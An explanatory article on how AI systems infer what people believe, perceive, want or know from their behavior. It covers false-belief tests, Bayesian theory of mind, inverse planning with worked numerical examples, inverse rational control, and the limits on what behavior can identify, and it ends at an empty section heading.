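# What AI systems can infer about hidden human knowledge from observed behavior

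## What it means to infer knowledge from behavior

Inferring knowledge from behavior means working out what a person believes, has noticed or knows how to do from their movements, gaze, answers and choices. People do this all day, and researchers now build AI systems that attempt it. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, give the example of a hungry student who leaves his office to buy lunch. He can see a Korean food truck close by, but he walks past it and around a building to a second parking spot that he could not see from his door. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one.

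People who watch an animation of this scene tend to conclude that he wanted a third truck, a Mexican one, which is not on campus that day. He passed up Korean food, so he was hoping for something he liked more. He also turned away from Lebanese food, so he was not hoping for that, and he probably would not have made the walk unless he thought the Mexican truck might be there. His path also shows that he could not see the far spot until he rounded the building, when he saw the Lebanese truck. None of this is certain, since he may have just wanted a walk.

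### Percepts, beliefs and knowledge

A percept is what a person has seen, heard or otherwise sensed at a given moment. A belief is the set of probabilities the person assigns to possible states of the world, here that the far spot holds the Mexican truck, the Lebanese truck or nothing. A desire is the value the person places on an outcome, such as eating at a particular truck, which the student weighs against the effort of walking. Percepts change beliefs, and beliefs and desires together produce actions, so an action can be evidence about all three.

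Some researchers use a coarser notion of belief. *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, defines a belief as a single proposition that a character takes to be true, with a label of true, false or unknown. This is easier to score than a set of probabilities, but it cannot represent a student who thinks the Mexican truck is probably there but isn't sure.

Knowledge here means a true belief, or a mastered skill, that a person can act on. Many philosophers and psychologists use a stricter definition. *Knowledge before belief* (Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2020) argues that people who credit someone with knowledge mean more than a belief that happens to be true, so a lucky guess about where a truck is parked would not qualify. Behavior alone seldom separates the lucky guesser from the person who knows, because both walk to the truck.

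Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and percepts to others and to use them to predict behavior. The online encyclopedia OECS gives the example of a woman searching through her purse: any onlooker assumes that she wants something and thinks it is in there. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the inferences yield predictions. They postponed the question of how accurate a chimpanzee's inferences are because it was too hard to test at the time, and they defined accuracy only as inferring a state on the same occasions as a human would. Much of the later work on machines has likewise measured whether inferences agree with people's, not whether they are true of the person observed.

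In the best-known test of theory of mind, someone moves an object while its owner is away. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, used two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally falsely believes the marble is still there. Two control questions, about where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning, check that the child has followed the story. All 61 children answered both correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 preschoolers without a diagnosis and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome were right on both trials. Of the 20 autistic children, 16 pointed both times to where the marble really was.

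The task uses a false belief because most predictions about other people require no thought about their minds. In *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, Bloom and German (2000) give the example of chocolate in a basket. Someone who knows it is there can expect a hungry person to look in the basket simply because that is where the chocolate is. The prediction shows whether the observer relied on the person's belief or on the facts only when the two differ. Bloom and German still wanted psychologists to stop treating the task as *the* test of theory of mind, because a child must also follow a narrative, remember two locations and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail similar puzzles that involve no beliefs. Bloom and German therefore regard a pass as informative but many failures as uninformative. *Re-evaluating Theory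 of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) warns that language models can pass or fail a given test for unintended reasons, so even a pass must be interpreted carefully. Most other classic tests are weaker evidence because they can be passed without representing anyone else's mental state, according to the review *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*

Ignorance differs from false belief. Someone who never learned where the marble was thinks it could be in many places, and so asks or searches around. Sally is nearly certain it is in the basket, so she goes straight to the wrong place. According to OECS, preschool children understand that a person can be ignorant before they understand that a person can be mistaken. An assistant that cannot tell the two apart will offer information to people who need a correction.

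### What an observer may be after

The observer, meaning the person or AI system that watches, may want to infer the student's *beliefs*, such as what he expected to find behind the building. The observer may also want to know what he has *noticed*. Geometry helps with this by showing whether a wall blocked his view, and Baker and colleagues assume in their model that he notices everything in his line of sight. But people sometimes look straight at things and miss them, so a clear view establishes only that he could have noticed them.

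*Skills* require a different kind of evidence. An observer needs a run of answers before concluding that a pupil has mastered a method for subtracting fractions, because a single answer may be a lucky guess or a slip.

Finally, the observer may care less about the person than about a part of the *world* that only the person can see. If the student had gone around the building and not come back, someone at the office door could conclude that a truck was parked on the other side and that the student liked it better than the Korean one. In the game from *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), one of several wizards holds an amulet, and an observer rules out wizards by watching another player search. Phillips and colleagues think this kind of learning is the main reason people keep track of what others know.

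### Bayes' rule and three ways to apply or avoid it

Bayes' rule turns observations like these into probabilities. In words: the probability of a mental state after the observer has seen some behavior is proportional to how probable the state was beforehand, multiplied by how probable the behavior would be if the person were in that state. With *m* for the mental state and *b* for the behavior:

P(m | b) ∝ P(b | m) × P(m)

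The bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every candidate state and then scales the results so they add up to one.

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives an example of the rule. Zoe meets Ali at a bar, and because Ali favors bars close to work, she now thinks it more likely that his office is nearby. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Zoe had given City Hall a 20 percent chance of being Ali's workplace, and suppose Ali would choose this bar with 60 percent probability if he worked there and 15 percent if he worked anywhere else. The products 0.2 × 0.6 and 0.8 × 0.15 both equal 0.12, so the chance of City Hall rises to one half. Ali is four times as likely to choose this bar if he works at City Hall, but Zoe still ends up at even odds because City Hall was unlikely to begin with. When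 an observer tests many people for the same mental state, the starting probability is the base rate, which is the share of those people who have that state.

AI systems infer mental states from behavior in three main ways. Inverse planning models how a person with given beliefs and desires would sensibly act, then works backward from the observed action to the beliefs and desires that would make it sensible. A direct mapping learns from data which visible cues go with which mental states, without a planning model, much as one might assume that people want whatever they reach for. The newest method is to give a language model a description of the scene and ask it what the person thinks.

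In practice, systems mix the routes. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes systems in which a language model estimates how probable an action would be under each hypothesis, and an inverse-planning procedure uses those estimates to weigh the hypotheses. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, holds that pattern recognition can predict where someone will go but cannot explain why. The explanation helps an assistant decide whether the student needs to be told that the Mexican truck is away, but the prediction is enough to avoid colliding with him.

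### Watching and probing

A passive observer can't choose what behavior to see, and much behavior fits several mental states equally well. If the student had bought lunch at the Korean truck straight away, the observer could not have told whether he liked Korean food best or assumed that nothing better was parked behind the building. An observer who probes can choose to show or ask something that people with different beliefs will respond to differently, as a teacher does with a question that separates two common misunderstandings. But the person also perceives the probe, which can change the beliefs the observer is trying to infer. A friend who mentions that the Mexican truck is away today may learn from the student's face what he was hoping for, but also changes what the student believes.

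Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, objects to the view that inference is passive observation. The false-belief task makes the child an uninvolved onlooker, and Jung argues that roboticists took from it the assumption that behavior already contains its meaning and a robot need only decode it. In real interaction, according to Jung, every action also tests how the other person will respond, and a raised hand becomes a greeting partly through that response. This argument is persuasive for greetings but less so for a question such as where the student thought the Mexican truck was, because that question had an answer before anyone responded to him.

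### How anyone knows what the person really knew

A researcher can judge whether an inference is correct only by comparing it with a reference standard, which is whatever the study treats as the right answer about the person's mental state. Every such standard is a substitute for the mental state, because researchers can't observe that state directly.

The firmest standard for judging what a person knows comes from controlling what they see. Bloom and German recount an experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds watched an attractive toy being placed on a high shelf while a parent was either present or absent. When the children later asked for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture toward it if the parent had been absent. The experimenter could be sure that an absent parent had not seen where the toy went, but less sure that a present parent had, because that parent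 may not have been paying attention. This method also requires a staged situation.

Recordings can partly replace the staging. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025), two annotators labeled the mental states of a searcher and a director who were talking each other through a task. They did this first without video, then with footage from the searcher's head camera and the director's screen. The labels made with video became the standard for judging language models. The footage shows what was in front of the searcher, but the annotators still had to judge how the searcher understood it.

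The answer is exact for a scripted character such as Sally, because she has no mind beyond the script. Tests built on such characters can show whether an observer draws the conclusion that follows from the story, but not whether it would be right about a living person, whose attention wanders. *BASIS* (2026) also points out that a model may report a character's belief correctly without using that belief to decide what to do next.

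Many studies take the judgment of human observers as the standard. Baker and colleagues did so with animations of a triangle, which has no beliefs for observers to get right or wrong. Close agreement between their model and the observers therefore supports the model as an account of how people read others. Baker and colleagues concede that people may assume rational behavior where there is none. The benchmark *DialToM* (2026) relies on lay people who write down what a speaker in a conversation has in mind, after scoring at least 80 percent on a screening test. This screening removes careless workers, but it may also remove people who read the conversation differently. *Theoretical limitations on mindreading measures*, from the British autism research center CRAE, illustrates the risk of relying on agreement among observers. Most viewers would say that an actor in tears is sad, but the actor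 probably is not.

Asking the person may be the best way to learn some things, such as what they expected a moment ago. But self-report depends on memory, honesty and the ability to put knowledge into words, which skilled people often lack. Young children show the memory problem clearly. Shown a candy tube, they say that it holds candy. When the experimenter reveals a pencil inside and asks what they had thought was there, the younger ones typically fail to acknowledge their earlier mistake, as Bloom and German report. Adults do better, but when asked after the event, they can still report what they know now instead of what they thought then.

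An inference about what someone knows can be checked against their later performance, without relying on anyone's opinion. If a system infers that a pupil has mastered fractions, the pupil's next test can check that inference. A system that predicts well is useful even if it is wrong about what the pupil knows. But accurate predictions don't prove that the inference was right, because a wrong account of someone's mind can still produce the right forecast, as in the chocolate example. People also learn and forget between the inference and the test, so the result may not reflect what they knew when the inference was made.

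Researchers then score how well the inferences match the standard, usually in one of three ways. *Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the two agree. It depends heavily on the base rate. If 90 percent of drivers noticed a sign, a system that always answers "noticed" is 90 percent accurate without inferring anything. *Correlation*, usually written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. A model whose ratings were always half the human ratings would have a correlation of 1, so a high correlation does not mean that the numbers are right. *AUC*, or area under the curve, applies when a system gives each person a score for having some mental state. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the state scores higher than a randomly chosen person who lacks it, with ties counting as half. An AUC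 of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

AUC does not depend on the base rate, which makes results from different groups easier to compare but can also make a test for something rare look more useful than it is. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 recognize an object, and a test flags 9 of them along with 99 of the other 990. The test discriminates well by most standards, but 99 of the 108 people it flags do not recognize the object.

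## Theory: working backward from actions to beliefs and perceptions

Inverse planning gets the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs from a forward model, which simulates how someone with given beliefs and desires would act. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compare the method to vision, which infers a scene from an image and so reverses what computer graphics does. In both inverse planning and vision, many causes could have produced the same evidence, so working backward is harder than working forward and requires strong assumptions about which causes are plausible.

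### The forward model: perceive, update, plan

The three steps of Baker and colleagues' food-truck model also apply to a woman who wants her keys, which are either in a nearby drawer or on a shelf at the far end of the house.

She *perceives* part of her surroundings. Baker and colleagues model this part as an isovist, the region of all points with an unobstructed line to her position. It covers 360 degrees, so the simulated person sees behind her as well as in front. An earlier version of the model, in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), also included a chance that the person fails to notice something in plain view.

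She then *updates her belief* by applying Bayes' rule herself:

b₁(y) ∝ Pr(o | x, y) × b₀(y)

Here *y* is a possible state of the world, *x* is her position and *o* is what she sees from there. Her old belief is b₀ and her new one is b₁. Suppose she thinks the drawer and the shelf equally likely, glances at the shelf and sees no keys. If she would overlook keys on the shelf one time in five, the products are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the shelf and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the drawer. Her probability for the drawer rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83.

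Finally, she *plans*, weighing what she expects to gain against the effort. In the food-truck model, each step has a small constant cost. The student's desires stay fixed during an episode, but his beliefs change as he sees more.

A model of this kind is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, how each action changes the state, what the agent may observe in each state, and the rewards and penalties. The agent is the person, animal or program whose behavior the model describes. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent always knows the state. The 2009 model by Baker and colleagues was of this simpler kind, so it could infer goals but could not represent a mistaken belief.

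Beliefs also keep planning manageable. Without them, the agent would need a rule for what to do after every possible history of actions and observations, and *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (2025) notes that the number of such rules grows exponentially with the length of the task. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there can be more than a million different histories after ten steps. A belief condenses the history into one set of probabilities, which is all an ideal planner needs from the past.

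POMDP planning also accounts for trips that people make just to look. Baker and colleagues imagine a window in the wall that hides the far parking spot. If the window is closer than the corner of the building, the model can predict that the student will go to the window first. It doesn't need a separate curiosity drive to predict this, because finding out which truck is in the far spot helps the student get lunch.

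### The softmax choice rule

People do not always take the best available action, so the planning step needs some randomness. Under the softmax choice rule, better actions are exponentially more likely:

Pr(a | b) = exp(β × Q(b, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(b, a′))

Q(b, a) is the expected utility of action *a* for someone with belief *b*, meaning the total value minus cost she can expect if she takes that action now and plans well afterward. The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions *a′*, so the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β sets how consistently she picks the best action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she becomes almost certain to take the best action. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on β and the difference in utility. At β = 0.5, an advantage of 2 makes the better action about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

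Baker and colleagues chose β to fit the judgments of the people who watched their animations. The best-fitting values were 2.5 in one experiment and 1.5 in another. These values reflect how consistent the onlookers expected a walker to be. To be accurate about real people, a system would need to estimate β from their behavior.

### The Bayesian theory-of-mind equation

Bayesian theory of mind inverts this forward model. For a single action, Baker and colleagues write:

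Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

*P* stands for the percept here, so probability is written Pr. *A* is the action, *D* the person's desires and *S* the situation, which includes both the state of the world and the person's position. *B* covers the belief before the percept, B₀, and the belief after it, B₁. The left-hand side is therefore the probability of a complete explanation of the action: what the situation was, what the person saw, what she believed before and after, and what she wanted. The factors on the right are:

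- **Pr(B₀, D, S)**, the prior: how plausible this combination of initial belief, desires and situation was before the person did anything.
- **Pr(P | S)**, perception: how likely the person was to see *P* in this situation, given the sight lines.
- **Pr(B₁ | P, B₀)**, belief updating: how likely someone who started with B₀ and saw *P* was to end up with B₁. For a perfect Bayesian, this is 1 for the correct new belief and 0 for any other.
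- **Pr(A | B₁, D)**, planning: how likely someone with that new belief and those desires was to take the action, by the softmax rule.

For a longer path, the observer repeats the calculation at every step, and each new belief becomes the starting point for the next.

Because *S* is on the left-hand side, the observer can also infer parts of the world that only the agent can see. In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues hid three food carts from the observer. The agent prefers cart A to cart B and cart B to cart C, and A or B may be closed. He looks at the north spot, goes on until he can see the west spot, then returns north to eat. He passes up the north cart at first, so it is not an open A. If the west spot held C, he would go on to look for A in the east. The best explanation is that B is in the north, A is in the west but closed, and C is in the east.

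The model is restricted to agents that do not think about the observer, so they never hide what they know or act for show. Baker and colleagues point out that their model is a special case of an interactive POMDP, in which agents can model one another to any depth.

### A worked example

Suppose finding the keys is worth 10 to the woman, a trip to the drawer subtracts 1 from that, a trip to the shelf subtracts 3, and β is 0.5. She goes to the shelf. The observer starts with three equally likely hypotheses about the probability she assigns to the keys being in the drawer: 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. She has seen nothing new, so her belief has not changed and only the prior and the planning factor matter.

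If she gives the drawer a probability of 0.9, going there has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and going to the shelf has 0.1 × 10 − 3 = −2. The drawer's advantage is 10, which becomes 5 when multiplied by β, so she goes to the shelf with probability 1 / (1 + e⁵), or about 0.007. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Her probability for the drawer | Utility of drawer | Utility of shelf | Probability that she goes to the shelf | Posterior |
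|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | −2 | 0.007 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.27 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 6 | 0.95 | 78% |

The observer divides each probability in the fourth column by the column's total to get the posteriors. The walk to the shelf looks like strong evidence that she expects to find the keys there.

Now suppose she is equally likely to want the keys or an umbrella, which is also worth 10 and which she knows is on the shelf. There are now six hypotheses, one for each pairing of a desire with a belief about the keys. If she wants the umbrella, she goes to the shelf with probability 0.98 whatever she thinks about the keys. The posterior for the last belief falls from 78 percent to about 46 percent, and the belief that had been almost ruled out rises to 24 percent. The observer now gives a 71 percent chance that she wanted the umbrella, in which case the walk is no evidence of what she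 believes about the keys.

Baker and colleagues illustrated the same trade-off in 2011 with the example of Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been nearly sure it was closed but so desperate for a book that he took the chance. If he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he probably knew the library was closed and came to use the drop box. The proofs in the next section show that sometimes no amount of observation can separate such explanations.

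The answer also depends on β. If the keys are her only possible aim, the posterior probability of the last belief is 47 percent when β is 0.1 and 98 percent when β is 2. An observer who sets β too high, assuming people act more consistently than they do, will infer too much from each step.

So far she has had only one choice. Suppose she can try the other place if the first is empty, and that going there takes the same effort as before. Starting with the wrong place now only wastes a trip, so the order in which she searches reveals less about her beliefs. At β = 0.5, the posterior for the last belief drops from 78 to 49 percent. A POMDP accounts for such second chances because it evaluates whole sequences of actions.

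### Computing the answer by enumeration

The simplest way to invert the model is to list every hypothesis and calculate its probability, as in the keys example. In their 2011 model, Baker and colleagues allowed seven values for the desire for each truck, from −20 to 100. Three trucks give 343 combinations of desires, and a fourth would raise the number to 2,401. They solved a separate planning problem for each combination, then paired each combination with a grid of possible initial beliefs.

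The three hidden carts can occupy three spots in six ways, and two of them can each be open or closed, which makes 24 possible worlds. Baker and colleagues computed plans for each combination of world and initial belief, then calculated the probability of the observed path under each combination.

Each of these planning problems can be hard, because finding the best plan for a POMDP is intractable in general, although Baker and colleagues note that approximate solvers can handle problems with millions of states. They also suggest a way to avoid considering every combination of beliefs and desires at once. The observer could first infer the desires from the whole path, assuming that all initial beliefs are equally likely, and then use those desires to infer the beliefs. They left developing and testing such algorithms to later work.

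### Following unfinished and failed plans

Enumeration computes complete plans before the person moves. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by assuming that people don't plan that far ahead. Its simulated agent examines a limited number of possible future states, called its search budget, and heads for the most promising one it has found. It plans again when it reaches the end of its plan or something unexpected happens. The budget varies at random, with medium-sized budgets the most common. Most of the agent's mistakes therefore come from planning too little, whereas under the softmax rule they are random slips in choosing actions.

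The inference algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, uses sequential Monte Carlo, which replaces the full list of hypotheses with a limited sample. Each sampled hypothesis, or particle, consists of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When the observer sees a new move, the algorithm:

1. extends each particle by one move, doing new planning only if the particle's plan has run out;
2. raises or lowers the particle's weight according to how well its predicted state matches the observed one;
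3. if a few particles hold most of the weight, copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones.

An optional step can bring back a goal that the algorithm dropped too early, or replace part of a plan from the point where it departed from the observed path.

This approach can infer an agent's goal even when its plan fails. In one game, an agent collects keys, each of which opens one door, to reach one of three gems. In one run, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, when it should have collected two other keys first, and can no longer reach that gem. A method that assumes every goal is achievable would have to rule out the blue gem, but Sequential Inverse Plan Search infers that it is the goal, because a short-sighted search for that gem would produce this mistake.

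In another run, the agent turns back to fetch a key it had neglected. Sequential Inverse Plan Search switches its inference to the correct gem, while a softmax model continues to favor the wrong one because it treats turning back as a plausible random slip.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their algorithm with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what to do in every state for each possible goal. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of a path, and the average computing time per step.

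| Task | Possible goals | Correct, plan search | Correct, inverse reinforcement learning | Seconds per step, plan search | Seconds per step, inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 | 154 |
| Block words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28.0 | 1,069 |

The scores of 33 and 5 percent are what guessing would achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning had not finished its calculations on those tasks within its limit of 250,000 iterations. It scored 80 and 100 percent when Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it the paths in advance so that it could concentrate on the relevant states, which would be impossible in live use. The results therefore favor plan search mainly because the computation it needs remains manageable in large problems. In the taxi task, which has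 only 125 states, inverse reinforcement learning was faster and more accurate.

The simulated agents in this comparison either planned perfectly or planned the way the algorithm assumes. As a check, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also had five people complete 30 runs each. The algorithm ranked the true goal first in 79 percent of cases with the gems and 73 percent with the block words, again after three quarters of the path. These results are encouraging but come from a small pilot in two games.

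The algorithm infers goals and plans but not beliefs. The agent it models always plans from the true state of the game, so a wrong turn caused by a false belief would look like short-sightedness. An assistant needs to tell these apart so that it corrects a misinformed person's belief instead of reminding them to think ahead, as it would a short-sighted person.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, include beliefs in a similar forward model and use a fast search algorithm for planning. They tested the model in a version of the wizard game in which the other player already knows who holds the amulet. On one map, the model needed to observe only about three moves, because the player turned toward a particular wizard at that point. With two more wizards on the map, it needed seven.

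### Inverse rational control

The hungry student may be wrong about which truck is behind the building, but he understands how trucks, walls and walking work. People can also be wrong about how the world behaves. Someone who leaves a bus stop after five minutes may be impatient or may think buses are rare. Inverse rational control looks for assumptions about how the world changes and what observations mean that would make such behavior rational. These assumptions are the agent's internal model. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, treat the search as an inverse POMDP, looking for the assumptions, rewards and costs that make the observed actions most probable.

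Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and the box's color gives an unreliable hint about whether food is there. They gave the animal false assumptions. In the first box, food appeared with a probability of 0.15 per time step and disappeared with a probability of 0.05, but the animal assumed 0.2 and 0.1. The animal received a reward of 1 for a piece of food, a penalty of 0.3 for opening a box, and a penalty for moving. The inference program had to recover the assumptions and the penalties from 5,000 time steps of actions and observations.

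The program used expectation-maximization. It first estimates what the animal probably believed at each moment, based on a guess about the animal's assumptions and costs. It then uses those beliefs to adjust the guess so that the observed actions become more probable. It repeats these two steps until the fit stops improving, which may happen at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

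The estimates came close to the true values, and the inferred beliefs about the boxes correlated strongly with the animal's actual beliefs. The remaining errors apparently offset one another, much like the trade-off between the keys and the umbrella. The fitted animal expected food to appear more often and vanish less often than the original did, but a higher penalty for opening a box kept it from opening boxes too often. When Wu and colleagues simulated a second animal with the estimated values, its waiting times and mix of actions were similar to the original's, so matching behavior did not guarantee that every assumption was right.

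*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) reports another successful recovery from simulated agents in a foraging task, this time with simulated brain activity as well as behavior.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to smooth movement. In its task, a "firefly" flashes briefly on the ground and the agent has to stop close to where it was. The agent can estimate its speed from the motion of the ground's texture, but there are no landmarks, so it must keep track of its position and how unsure it is. The observer sees where the agent goes but not the noisy signals it receives, so it has to average over many simulated versions of those signals. The method closely recovered the simulated agent's parameters from 500 attempts, each with about 5 to 15 time points.

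With simulated agents, researchers can check the inferred assumptions against the true ones, because they programmed the agents. They also made the agents rational by the method's own definition, and a real animal offers neither advantage. Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, describes the first application of inverse rational control to experimental data, from monkeys that used a joystick to steer toward the firefly. Alefantis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct policy identification via model-based belief update*, computed the beliefs of a monkey that foraged among three boxes, but they assumed that it had already learned how the boxes worked. The computed beliefs behaved roughly like a timer for each box, running at a speed that depended on the box's quality. These are the beliefs a well-informed monkey should have held, so they cannot show whether this monkey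 was mistaken.

Related methods have been somewhat more successful with people, in simpler tasks. Straub, Rothkopf and Diedrichsen (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, analyzed three published experiments, including ones in which people followed a moving target with a computer mouse. They estimated how clearly each person saw the target, how variable and effortful their movements were, and how they assumed the target moved. Someone who wrongly expects the target to keep its speed, for example, will overshoot. Their model explained the data better than models of perception alone, which treat sluggish movement as poor vision. A conventional vision test can check the estimate of how clearly people saw, but not the estimate of how they assumed the target moved.

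The mouse-tracking problem has an exact solution because the target's motion follows linear equations and all the noise is Gaussian. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub and Koeppl, 2023) handles more complicated tasks by using a linear approximation at each point. The method could separate uncertain perception from the cost of acting, even when people moved partly to get a better look.

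### What each method needs in advance

Each of these methods depends on information that the researchers supply before the observer sees any behavior.

| Method | What it infers | What it needs in advance | What makes it expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration (Baker and colleagues) | Beliefs, desires, percepts and hidden parts of the scene | A map with sight lines, lists of possible beliefs, desires and worlds with their priors, and β | The number of combinations multiplies with each added object or hidden fact, and the desires and worlds need their own plans |
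| Sequential Inverse Plan Search (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | Goals and partial plans | A finite list of goals, the rules of the environment, a planning algorithm and settings for the search budget | The number of particles, at 10 per goal in the tests, and the difficulty of each new search |
| Inverse rational control with discrete beliefs (Wu and colleagues) | Assumptions about the world, costs, and beliefs over time | The structure of the task, and a record of the agent's observations and actions | The number of belief levels multiplies with each hidden quantity, and every new guess requires new planning |
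| Inverse rational control with continuous movement (Kwon and colleagues) | The same | The equations of the task with unknown parameters, the form that beliefs take, and a record of the world and the agent's actions | A long training run that covers all parameter values, followed by repeated simulation for each agent |

If an observer divides the belief about each box into ten levels, two boxes give 100 combinations and five give 100,000. Kwon and colleagues avoid such a grid by describing a belief with a best estimate and a margin of uncertainty. They also train a single neural network that takes the agent's assumptions as an input, so they don't have to solve a new planning problem for every guess about those assumptions. However, a best estimate with a margin of uncertainty cannot represent the belief of a person who thinks the keys are in one of two distant places and certainly not in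 between.

More computing power does not help if the correct explanation is missing from the list. An observer who never considered the umbrella would stay 78 percent confident about the keys, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake. Researchers know the possible goals in a laboratory game because they designed them, but in a home or office somebody has to guess what people might want. *AutoToM* (2025) automates part of this work by using a language model to propose which mental states to include and revising the proposal as needed.

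## Theory: when behavior cannot settle what a person knows

An observer may be unable to pick out the correct explanation even after listing it as a candidate. Watching for longer helps when the observer has too little data, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that predict exactly the same behavior. An explanation is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out.

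A man has laundry on the line on a cloudy morning. The effort of taking it in lowers his utility by 2, and wet laundry would lower it by 5. He thinks the chance of rain is 80 percent, so leaving it out has an expected loss of 0.8 × 5 = 4, and taking it in is better by 2. His neighbor thinks the chance of rain is only 20 percent, but wet laundry would lower her utility by 20, so her expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4, and taking it in is better by 2 for her too. Under the softmax choice rule, only the difference in utility matters, so with the same β they take in their laundry equally often. By Bayes' rule, an observer's odds between the two explanations do not change, even after a thousand cloudy mornings. In the keys example, wanting the umbrella and expecting the keys on the shelf predicted the walk with slightly different probabilities, so repeated walks would eventually have distinguished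 the two explanations.

### Counting the unknowns

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how large this gap becomes when people make a series of choices. Suppose a person can be in |S| different states and has |A| actions to choose from in each. The most that an observer can learn from behavior is how often the person picks each action in each state. The probabilities within a state add up to one, so this comes to |S|(|A| − 1) numbers. The structure that produces the behavior has

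1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

unknowns. The first is how heavily the person discounts the future, the next group is the rewards, and the last is the person's beliefs about where each action leads from each state. With 10 states and 3 actions, the observer has 20 numbers from which to work out 321, and 300 of the 321 are beliefs. Not all of those 300 are free, because each set of ten probabilities must add up to one, but the remaining 270 are still far too many.

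Any behavior can be explained by assuming that the person likes doing whatever they do. Rawat and Rust write this as a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability. For example, suppose a commuter turns left every morning because the left road leads to a bridge. The explanation that she enjoys turning left fits her behavior perfectly. But it also predicts that she will keep turning left if the city closes the bridge, because it assumes she doesn't care where the road goes.

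This explanation is one of infinitely many that fit the same behavior. An observer can construct another by imagining that the person receives a payment on arriving in a state and pays it back on leaving, with an adjustment for discounting. Whatever their size, the payments cancel out over time, so the person's best behavior stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes this ambiguity to the model rather than to any particular method, so richer data cannot remove it. However, the observer calculates the payments from the current probabilities of where each action leads. If those probabilities change, the payments no longer cancel, and explanations that were equivalent predict different behavior.

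### The same past, different predictions

The two neighbors are a small example of this. Suppose both hear that rain is certain, but their laundry is now hanging across town and each would lose 6 by fetching it. The man leaves his laundry there because he would lose only 5 by doing so, while the woman fetches hers because she would otherwise lose 20. An observer who had watched them behave identically for years could not have predicted which of them would go.

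Knowing what someone wants doesn't always solve this. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an AI agent whose goal is known and whose beliefs are correct for every situation where anyone has observed it. In their example, the agent chooses between two treatments and knows how often each succeeds, both overall and at each level of blood pressure. Doctors then consider using it for patients who take a second drug that holds blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that match everything observed so far but give different predictions for these new patients. Their equations give these success rates:

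| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients observed so far, both models | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% |

An agent with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an agent with the second would choose treatment 0. The past data still narrow the possibilities a little, since the agent can believe that treatment 1 is at most 80 percentage points better or 40 points worse for the new patients. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not what, the data rule out no choice. The mathematics also applies to people, though few people know the success rates of their options this precisely.

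An observer can sometimes predict behavior reliably without knowing which explanation of it is correct. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that a quantity can be identified if it is the same under every reward that fits the behavior. If taking in the laundry lowers the reward by 3 instead of 2 and the weather is the same, the advantage falls to 1 for both neighbors, and the observer can predict their choices without knowing what either believes.

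### Why simplicity does not help

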